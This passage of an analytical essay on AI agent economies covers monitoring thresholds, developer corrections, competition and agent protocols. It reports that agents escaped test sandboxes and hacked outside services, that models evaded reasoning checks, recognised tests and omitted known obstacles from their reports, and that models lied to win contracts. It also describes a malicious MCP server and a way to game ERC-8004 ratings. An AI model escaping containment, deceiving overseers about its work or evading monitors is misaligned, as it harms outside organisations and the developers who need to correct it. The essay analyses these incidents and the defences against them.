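| **0.25%** | 0.125% | +0.125% |
| **0.5%** | 0.5% | about 0 |
| **1%** | 2% | −1% |
| **5%** | 50% | −47.5% |

The check eliminates machines that overproduce by 1% but misses many that overproduce by 0.25%. Halving the fault halves the copying advantage but reduces the chance of being caught to a quarter of what it was. For a small enough fault, the advantage is therefore always larger than the chance of being caught. Further small errors can then add to the first until the machines produce only more machines.

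In this example, better monitoring greatly slows the spread of faults. The fastest-spreading fault doubles its numbers in about 560 generations when *a* is 0.05, and in about 14,000 when *a* is 0.01. The theorem covers which type grows faster but not how long a takeover would take, so "arbitrarily precise" monitoring can fail in theory and still be adequate for as long as matters in practice.

The result also depends on large errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.05 were equally likely, a machine that overproduced by 0.1% would fail the check 1% of the time, and scrapping would be enough to stop it. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly, without a sudden drop to zero at the limit.

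Their economy lacks the defence that developers provide, because nobody in it can repair the software. A developer that noticed the fault could remove it from every copy under its control, but the developer would face the same problem with small deviations. An agent that makes one false refund claim in 10,000 orders gains little from it, and is correspondingly hard to tell from one that occasionally makes an honest mistake.

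People still decide which AI agents to copy, whereas the machines in the model copy themselves. This difference is shrinking where developers use one AI model to build the next. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is its first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the risks that OpenAI considered as a result, which include a model affecting later models by altering evaluation code or generating unsuitable training data.

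### OpenAI's corrections in 2026

OpenAI's first correction of the summer repaired its systems but did not change how its agents behaved. In early July, agents that the company was testing on hacking tasks found ways onto the internet and shared them with other agents on an improvised message board. By 4 July they had overloaded a server and caused an outage. OpenAI says its security team blocked one known route, removed exposed passwords and keys, and later rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed. Later that month, agents broke out again and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

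After the attack, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that involved executing code or using tools with internet access, and later let tasks restart one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, although some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

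A pause by itself doesn't remove any agent from the population. It affects selection only if the developer uses the time to change the next model, and there is some evidence that OpenAI did. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation where the attack happened and added tempting targets in the surrounding security system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, where an automatic reviewer had just refused an agent permission to do something, Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

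These results are the best evidence from 2026 that a correction can carry over from one model to the next. But they come from OpenAI's own tests, one of which the company wrote with this incident in mind. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual protections against hacking, so the 56% does not measure how often Sol misbehaved in ordinary use. According to thezvi, Astra was also very good at recognising when it was being tested, which makes a perfect score harder to interpret.

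The second pause came within weeks of the first. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models now train without internet access, which OpenAI describes as "an offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This restriction on the models' tools protects outsiders for as long as it holds, whatever the models have learned. But customers will want agents that can use the internet, and for those agents OpenAI has to rely on training and monitoring.

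Anthropic took a similar step that summer. In a post of 31 August 2026, it said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By then, both companies had reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling its planned October release. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model fell short of safety standards. OpenAI said that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

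The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was less than two months after OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 never reached the public, but it is less clear that its replacement is free of the same fault. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. This is similar to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem on a page headed "Blocker Deception".

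OpenAI may still have improved on GPT-6.1, since the published comparison is with GPT-6. But it released a model that was worse than GPT-6 on this point and better at complex professional work. Under the decision rule, OpenAI would do this if the remaining fault harmed it less than another delay would.

All these corrections concerned behaviour that threatened OpenAI itself, its customers, or outsiders who could complain publicly. L was very large, because an attack on a well-known company brings press coverage and possible legal action, and OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. None of the cases involved an agent that quietly earned its user money at a supplier's expense, where L would be small and G would be positive. The cases are good evidence that developers correct agents when it is in their interest, but little evidence of what they do otherwise.

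### Whether corrections are getting cheaper

OpenAI's new safeguards have made catching misbehaviour more expensive. The company says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays". Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves.

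Users bear some of the burden too. OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. If such interruptions raised K in the refund example from 0.5 to 1.5, a developer facing an L of 10 would no longer correct the agent.

However, monitoring raises the chance that the developer finds out, and automation may lower K again. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems within the 11-day pause. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

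So far, this automation searches for weaknesses in an agent's surroundings. Automating the correction of the agent's behaviour is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as good behaviour and check that the agent has learned it. A model used for checking may share the blind spots of the model it checks, particularly if both were trained on the same data.

Training a replacement also seems to have become quick. The post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* says that GPT-6.1 could be trained largely within a week, and gives this as a reason to doubt that training pauses will mean much. If a developer can produce a new generation in a week, a two-week pause delays it by only two generations, and nobody could examine each one properly in that time. But the same speed makes it easier to discard a bad model. OpenAI could give up GPT-6.1 more easily because it did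 not need a year to make another.

### Copies and behaviour that correction does not reach

A developer can correct or withdraw only the copies of an agent that it controls, not those that users have downloaded as open weights. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make users install that version or delete the old one. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that users can modify open-weight models as they like. They can therefore train even the corrected version to misbehave again.

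Suppose 1,000 shopping agents run on the same model, 600 on the developer's computers and 400 on downloaded copies, and a fifth of each group makes false refund claims. A perfect correction stops the 120 cheating agents that the developer runs but not the other 80, so the share of agents that cheat falls from 20% to 8%. If 50 users of the corrected agents then switch to downloaded copies of the old version to get the refunds back, the share rises to 13%.

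When a model can be downloaded, each user decides whether to correct or withdraw their own copy. The user gains directly from the false claims and may have little reputation to lose. Merchants can still refuse to deal with that user, and courts can still hold the user liable, so market exclusion and the law matter more for open models than developer choice does. Some developers that don't publish their weights let business customers train a model further on their own data, which may undo part of a correction, but these developers can still cut the customer off.

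The other limit, which applies to every kind of model, is that a developer can correct only the behaviour it has detected, and it may not have detected much. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and testing in which its models used tools. It has since been reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

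Repeated correction may make the remaining faults harder to find. If a developer retrains a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the training discourages both the misbehaviour and the signs that the monitor detects. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks of its written reasoning in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising when it is in a test. The company has not shown that its corrections caused either change, and a more capable model might be better at both anyway. Whatever the cause, a clean test result is now weaker evidence that a correction has worked.

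Outside reviewers can find some of what a developer misses. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products. METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

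## When competition rewards developers whose agents defect

A developer that stops its agent from cheating may lose users to one that doesn't. If only one of two rival shopping agents makes false refund claims, its users get more money back, and some of the other agent's users will switch. So the gain a developer gives up by correcting its agent (G in the decision rule) depends partly on what its rivals do.

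Users have little reason to prefer an agent that deals honestly with others. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect users to want an agent that is capable, knows their preferences and acts on them faithfully. None of these qualities protects the other party to a deal. Users will also rely on word of mouth and benchmarks, and a benchmark that measures only how much an agent saves its user would favour agents that cheat suppliers. Shahidi and colleagues warn that using an agent can be rational for each person and still leave the market worse off, especially where agents impose costs on others.

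### Choosing an agent as a game

When two users each choose between an agent that always sends proper files and one that always sends junk, their choices have the same payoffs as the file-swapping game. The junk-sender earns its user 2 more whatever the other user chooses, so both users pay for junk-senders, and a developer that sells only honest agents has no customers.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat designing an agent as a move in such a game. Each player chooses its agent's models, prompts and tools, and its payoff is what it expects to earn when the agents interact. In their example, two firms use agents to bargain over a contract. A stronger model increases the joint gain, but the firm that uses it pays for it. The second firm can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which makes bargaining more efficient but gives that firm a larger share.

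The second firm has four options in all. The table shows two of them, with the first firm's payoff listed first.

| | Firm 2: strong model, no tool | Firm 2: cheap model with tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: strong model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| **Firm 1: cheap model** | 4.84, 2.24 | 3.90, 3.90 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better with the cheap model whatever the other does, and both earn 3.90, less than they would have earned with strong models and no tool. The result is the same when the second firm has all four options. The payoffs are invented, though, and the first firm's loss is only 0.01.

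If a platform bans the tool, both firms still choose cheap models, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The first firm gains 0.72, while the second loses only the 0.05 it would have gained by using the tool. A fee slightly above 0.05 would also stop the second firm from using it. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a ban requires a platform that controls which tools agents can use, and may hold back useful tools or encourage firms to evade it.

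### When delegation supports cooperation

Economists call it strategic delegation when you have someone else play a game for you in order to change how the other side plays. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. If each firm's agent simply maximises profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose the first firm tells its agent to act as if every unit sold brought in an extra 3. The second firm's agent sees this instruction and cuts its output to 3, because the price would otherwise fall too far. The first agent makes 6 units, and its firm earns 18 while the other earns 9.

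If both firms give this instruction, each makes 5 units and earns only 10. But a firm that dropped the instruction alone would earn 9, so neither wants to. Buyers benefit, since the price falls from 4 to 2.

The aggressive instruction raises the first firm's profit only because the rival can see it. If the rival didn't know about it and kept making 4 units, the first firm's agent would make 5.5 and earn 13.75, less than the 16 it earned without the instruction. Visibility can therefore encourage aggression as well as cooperation, depending on which instructions the firms can give.

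With a wider choice of instructions, cooperation becomes possible. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players hire agents under contracts that everyone knows, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the game's only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. For the two firms, one such outcome is for each to make 3 units and earn 18. Buyers would then pay 6 per unit, so this is also price collusion.

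In the file-swapping game, a user could tell their agent to send a proper file to any agent with the same instruction, and junk to all others. Two such agents earn 3 each. The agent earns 1 against an agent that always sends junk, and 5 against one that always sends proper files. A junk-sender would earn the same in both cases. A user therefore never does worse with this agent than with a junk-sender, and does better when the other user has chosen it too.

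The instruction works only if the other side can read it and trust that it will stay in force. A user who showed it and then secretly switched to sending junk would earn 5 instead of 3. If users can do that, the other side learns nothing from reading the instruction, and both go back to sending junk.

However, the instruction does not have to be fixed from the start. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* analyses two competing firms that can renegotiate their managers' contracts until those contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the firms can even reach the highest joint profit. The important condition is that neither side can change the terms after the other has relied on them.

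Most AI agents don't meet this condition, because a user can rewrite a prompt in seconds. A developer that runs the agent on its own computers could help by confirming to the other side which instruction is in force and blocking changes until the deal is done. This would give users something close to the visible "moral AI" in Ao and Wu's model, but the developer would have to refuse users who wanted to change their instructions mid-deal.

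Experiments with people suggest that such commitments can work. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people cooperated more when they delegated to autonomous but constrained agents. It attributes this to commitment, since participants couldn't change course mid-game or react emotionally to what others did. It also cites work in which delegation made people more selfish and more likely to cheat. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) adds that delegating a shared task can make it harder for group members to follow what the others are doing and infer what they intend.

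### Models tuned to win an audience

Training agents to win may also make them more misleading. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who each read both messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. The table covers a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o, a stronger model, compared the messages with the source material and flagged the misleading ones.

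| | Contests won against the untuned model | Misleading messages before tuning | Misleading messages after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

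Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One tuned model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The share of populist campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's posts became more accurate. Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches per 1,000. This difference could be noise, because three runs of the check on the untuned Llama gave rates between 1.8% and 2.5%.

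Misleading messages also did not always come with success. In the simpler version of the training, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but Qwen won only 50.1% of its contests. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

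The sales gain also appeared with real people, who preferred the tuned Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But neither the simulated nor the human audience could buy the product, learn that the description was wrong and then avoid the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated claims, but add that AI agents may increasingly do the buying, in which case a simulated audience would resemble the real one more closely.

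OpenAI did restrict this kind of tuning. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell.

### Agents that bid for contracts

Ordinary competition for work can also reward agents that overstate their abilities. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wanted an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charged at least $3,500 but needed 21 days, while the other could finish in 10 days but charged at least $6,500. To be honest, each bidder would have had to admit that it couldn't meet one of the client's requirements.

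GPT-4o played the client and chose the winner using only the bidders' statements. It was instructed to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, which offered better value, and which sounded trustworthy. A second copy of GPT-4o checked the statements against the bidders' true abilities, but the client never saw the results. The client never received the work either, so it couldn't discover a missed deadline or refuse to hire the bidder again.

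Initially, the six models made at least one false statement in 84% to 94% of sessions, without being told that they could deceive. Each agent then reviewed a session of five rounds and rewrote its own instructions once. GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more and lied in more of their turns.

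The size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Before the rewriting, the two bidders' success rates added up to no more than 16% for any model, although the client was instructed to pick one of them.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative can't displace once everyone uses it. But their experiment can't show whether a few honest bidders would spread among liars or die out, because it had no population in which successful agents were copied, and each agent changed its instructions only once.

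Some agents also received guidance before they rewrote their instructions. Those told to be honest often won, and Gemini won every contract under this guidance. Agents told to deceive coped better with unfamiliar jobs. In nine new scenarios, deceptive versions of Gemini and Qwen won every time, while Qwen's honest version won 67% of the time. Gemini and Kimi still lied when told to be honest. They lied in a smaller share of their turns, but made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. The prompt had warned them that getting caught would ruin their reputation, although agents had no reputations in this market.

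The experiment is good evidence that current models will misstate their abilities to a client that can judge them only by their promises. It is weaker evidence that competition caused this, because in most sessions the models were already lying before they had learned anything from the results.

### Rivalry and developers' own restraint

Competition can also change what developers are willing to promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if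 competitors are blazing ahead".

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was responding to competition it expected rather than to having already lost its position by pausing.

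Rivalry was only one of the reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) says that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It adds that some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for a single company to implement, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of protection for a model's weights was "currently not possible".

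Competition had earlier encouraged restraint. Within months of Anthropic's original policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic says it put in place the stricter safeguards it has needed so far at reasonable cost. Rivals seem to follow each other more readily when a promise costs little to keep.

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These resemble the instruction to send proper files only to agents that have the same instruction. Rivals can see these commitments but can't rely on them, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic can also still pause without the pledge it dropped, as it did with its higher-risk training environments that summer.

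The policy concerns catastrophic risks, not agents that cheat in trade, and Anthropic's post does not mention customers who left because of its safeguards. Some evidence suggests that users reward bad behaviour. OpenAI believed that users' ratings had helped make GPT-4o more flattering in 2025. But rating a flattering answer highly is different from cancelling a subscription over a refused request. Developers' records of why customers left would be better evidence of how much business they lose through restraint.

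### Repeat buyers, audits and liability

One reply to the bidding experiment is that real clients find out whether the work arrives on time. The results allow a rough test of how much this would matter. Qwen's deceptive version won 100% of the new contracts and its honest version 67%, so lying won an extra 0.33 contracts per bid. If each contract brings a profit of 1, and a client that catches a lie costs the bidder L, lying pays only if

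0.33 > c × L

where c is the chance of getting caught. If the client would otherwise have given the bidder ten more contracts, L is 10, and catching just over 3% of lies is enough. If the client hires only once and the bidder merely loses the profit on that job, L is 1, and clients have to catch a third. A missed deadline is obvious, so a bidder that wants more work from the same client has a strong reason not to lie about one. Faults that take years to appear are another matter.

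Future business deters lying only if the developer cares about it enough. *The Confidence Game* (2026) sets up a two-round game in which an agent earns 0.10 each time a user gives it a task, even if it fails. The agent can misstate how confident it is, and a number δ sets how much weight it gives to the first round. Suppose that an honest agent would lose the first task but get the second, while a lie would win the first and cost it the second with probability p. Lying then pays if

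δ > (1 − δ) × p

At δ = 0.2, an agent gains by lying unless the lie makes it lose the second task at least a quarter of the time. At δ = 0.5, it gains unless the lie always makes it lose the second task. A developer that needs customers this year to raise its next round of funding may be closer to δ = 0.5.

Liability has less effect when misleading claims are a rare by-product of a model that sells better. Real people chose the tuned Llama's pitches over the untuned model's 56.2% of the time. A seller using the tuned model against a rival using the untuned one would therefore expect about 62 more sales per 1,000 contests than the 500 it would expect if both used the untuned model. The tuned model also wrote about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. Even if a regulator caught every misleading pitch, each fine would have to exceed the profit on about 19 sales before the seller would go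 back to the untuned model.

But the seller could also check its pitches before publishing them. Only 26 in 1,000 were misleading, so by replacing those with accurate ones it would lose at most 26 sales for every 1,000 pitches. The seller would keep most of its advantage, and a much smaller fine would be enough to make the checks worthwhile. Audits and liability therefore work best when a developer can remove the deception and keep the rest of what makes the agent successful. A developer can't do this if the agent succeeds mainly by cheating, as a junk-sender does.

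The threat of losing repeat business protects only victims who have future business to withhold. A client can stop hiring a bidder that deceived it, but when a purchasing agent cheats a supplier that sells to it only once, the penalty has to come from a court, a platform or a regulator.

An outside penalty also solves a problem that no developer can solve alone. In the file-swapping game, if every user of a junk-sender faced a penalty of more than 2, developers would no longer lose customers by selling honest agents. The penalty has to cover all the competing developers, or users will move to those it leaves out. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers and that countries align their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

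## Protocol compatibility and network effects

A protocol could put the same penalty on every developer's agents without any new law if agents outside it found few partners to trade with. Each new member would make expulsion a harsher penalty, because an expelled agent would lose one more partner. But while a strict protocol is small, expulsion is a mild penalty, and few users have a reason to join.

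### Critical mass and lock-in

Katz and Shapiro (1985) observe in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* that people choose products with network effects partly by how many others they expect to choose them. These expectations can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects a new payment app to fail, nobody installs it and it fails, although it might have succeeded if people had expected it to. The critical mass is the share of users above which joining is worthwhile. Once a product passes it, each new user gives the next a better reason to join, while a product that falls short tends to lose the users it has.

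Katz and Shapiro also show that firms with large networks tend to oppose making their products compatible with rivals', even when this would increase overall welfare, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

Chance can decide which product reaches critical mass, as Arthur (1989) shows in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, users arrive one at a time in random order and choose permanently between two technologies. Half of them naturally prefer one and half the other, but everyone also gains from each earlier user of the technology they pick. If a user's natural preference is worth 5 and each earlier user adds 1, people pick their favourite as long as neither technology leads by more than 5 users, and the lead changes at random. Once one technology leads by 6, everyone joins it, including those who naturally prefer the other,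 so its lead can only grow.

With these numbers, one technology locks in after 36 users on average, in a market that may later have millions. If the two technologies start level, each has an even chance of locking in. A technology that starts 3 users ahead locks in three times out of four, whether or not it is better.

### A strict protocol against a permissive one

A strict protocol might require agents to prove who runs them, put down a deposit and accept rulings in disputes. Its permissive rival requires only correctly formatted messages. Let b be the value to a user of reaching every possible partner, c the cost of complying with the strict rules, and s the share of users on the strict protocol. If each user picks one protocol, the strict one is worth b × s − c and the permissive one b × (1 − s). The strict protocol is the better choice when

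s > 1/2 + c / 2b

With b = 10 and c = 2, the protocol needs more than 60% of users. If the burden of complying, c, is 6, it needs more than 80%, and if c is greater than b, no share is enough.

A permissive protocol with a head start benefits from the same effect. If it already has 70% of users, it is worth 7 to each of them, while the strict one is worth 1. A sponsor could pay people to join the strict protocol, but would have to offer more than 6 per user at first and keep paying something until the strict protocol's share passed 60%.

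Passing the threshold also does little to deter cheating at first. An agent expelled from the strict protocol can move to the permissive one, and it loses nothing by doing so when exactly 60% of the other agents are on the strict protocol. It loses 4 at 80% and 8 at 100%.

In the model so far, users have no reason to want strict rules, since they would each get 8 if everyone used the strict protocol and 10 if everyone used the permissive one. But if cheating lowers b to 6 on the permissive protocol, everyone would be better off on the strict one, with 8 each instead of 6. Joining the strict protocol still isn't worthwhile until half of all users are on it. Honest users would switch first, because a user whose agent does the cheating may still get 10 from the permissive protocol, and so would switch only once 60% of users were on the strict one.

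Many agents could support both protocols, because adding one mostly means adding software. An agent on the permissive protocol gains by adding the strict one if the partners it can reach only that way are worth more than the cost of complying. With b = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is only 20% of partners. A few large merchants that accepted only the strict protocol could therefore bring it into wide use.

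But the penalty for cheating is then small. If 30% of partners insist on the strict protocol, an expelled agent loses trade worth 3 but saves the 2 it was spending on compliance, so it is worse off by only 1. An agent can also follow the rules on one protocol and cheat on the other, unless its record carries over between them.

### What the agent protocols check

Two agents are compatible in format if each can read the other's messages. They are compatible in conduct if each also follows the rules the other relies on, such as delivering what a buyer has paid for. Network effects favour compatible formats directly, since an agent that sends unreadable messages can't trade, but they favour honest conduct only if the protocol, or somebody who controls access to it, excludes agents that cheat.

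The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A provider runs a "server", for example one that looks up flight prices, and any agent that supports MCP can use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's programming kits by July 2026, four times the rate at the start of the year. The number of users is far smaller, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

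A dishonest server can use MCP as long as its messages are well formed. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) notes that authorisation is optional and that the protocol doesn't define how to tie a session to an identity. A server can also change after a user has approved it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers' malicious server gave a harmless instruction at installation, then switched to one that made an agent reveal WhatsApp messages.

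The MCP Registry, the official directory of servers, excludes little more. Under its *Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep low-quality servers and those with security holes. The registry does make publishers prove that they own the name they publish under. A new version of the protocol, released in July 2026, tightened authorisation, although the security company Akamai warned in SecurityWeek that parts of the design leave security to whoever implements it. Authorisation controls who may use a server, so even a server with perfect authorisation can sell invented market data.

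Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents hand work to one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and the address to send work to. Network effects on format are easy to see in A2A's growth. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A within four months, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A year after A2A's launch, more than 150 organisations supported it, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Support may range from a public endorsement to daily use.

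An agent can sign its card, and other agents can check the signature. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it, so the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Signing is also optional, as the vendor guide *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes, and there is no standard registry from which a cheating agent could be removed.

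A2A is much stricter about format. Version 1.0, the first stable release, changed the messages so much that programs written for version 0.3 needed a compatibility mode to read them. A dishonest agent with a current Agent Card can therefore connect where an honest agent that hasn't updated may fail.

Ghumare adds that payment lies outside A2A, and several protocols compete to provide it. With x402, a server answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a transfer of digital dollars. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million such payments in 30 days on Base, one of the main blockchains that agents use. The payments, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, totalled only $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. Cards would be impractical for such small sums because a typical processor charges 30 cents plus a percentage.

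Under x402, a buyer that can't pay gets nothing, but the protocol doesn't block a seller that takes 5 cents and sends junk. Jin and colleagues also looked at how software projects responded to reported faults. Where payments had failed, developers made services wait until the money had arrived. This protects sellers, but buyers still have to pay first, with no assurance that they will get what they paid for.

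Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, concentrate on authorisation. Google's protocol has the user sign a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. Visa's has a Visa-approved agent sign its requests, so that a merchant can tell it from an unknown bot. Neither signature shows that the goods will arrive. However, card networks have rules, written decades ago for human merchants, that let buyers dispute payments and penalise merchants with too many disputes. A dishonest selling agent that took cards could therefore eventually lose the ability to do so.

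### A public record of conduct, and how people game it

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) comes closest to a protocol for conduct. It proposes three public blockchain registries that would let agents from different organisations choose partners without already trusting each other. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number, the reputation registry stores ratings from other parties, and the validation registry is meant to record independent checks, such as someone else rerunning the same job.

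Anyone can register an agent, and the registries cannot expel one. An agent that meets the protocol's format but cheats can therefore get in, and traders have to read its ratings and decide to refuse it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether the ratings are good enough for traders to do this. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, and found no validation registry in operation.

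| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file and a declared service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Ratings** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Ratings that cite no payment or task** | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| **Reviewers who appear to be coordinated** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents with no ratings left without those reviewers** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
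| **Typical cost of lifting an agent's score to 90** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Under the 2025 draft, only clients whose tasks an agent had accepted could have rated it. In the deployed version, any account can rate any agent except its own, and an owner can get round that exception by opening a new account. The draft rule would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's score, though an owner could still have accepted fake tasks from their own accounts.

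The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average, and one rating can move an average anywhere if its size has no practical limit. To move an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target t, an attacker submits the value

(n + 1) × t − n × m

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero, and the contract accepts values as large as 10 to the power of 38. Capping ratings at 100 would make scores only slightly harder to manipulate, because one extra rating of 100 would be enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90.

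The numbers also measure different things. Some reviewers gave marks out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 entries recorded an agent's revenue, so an unfiltered average could mix dollars with marks.

Xiong and colleagues treated reviewers as coordinated if the same account had first funded their accounts. A platform might fund the accounts of many unrelated customers, however, so the true share of fake reviewers could be lower. Other evidence also suggests coordination, such as groups of reviewers that worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and using the same wording. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a live tracker rather than a published study, later counted 912,753 ratings across more networks and attributed 34% of them to ten addresses. By its count, 92% of rated agents had a single rater.

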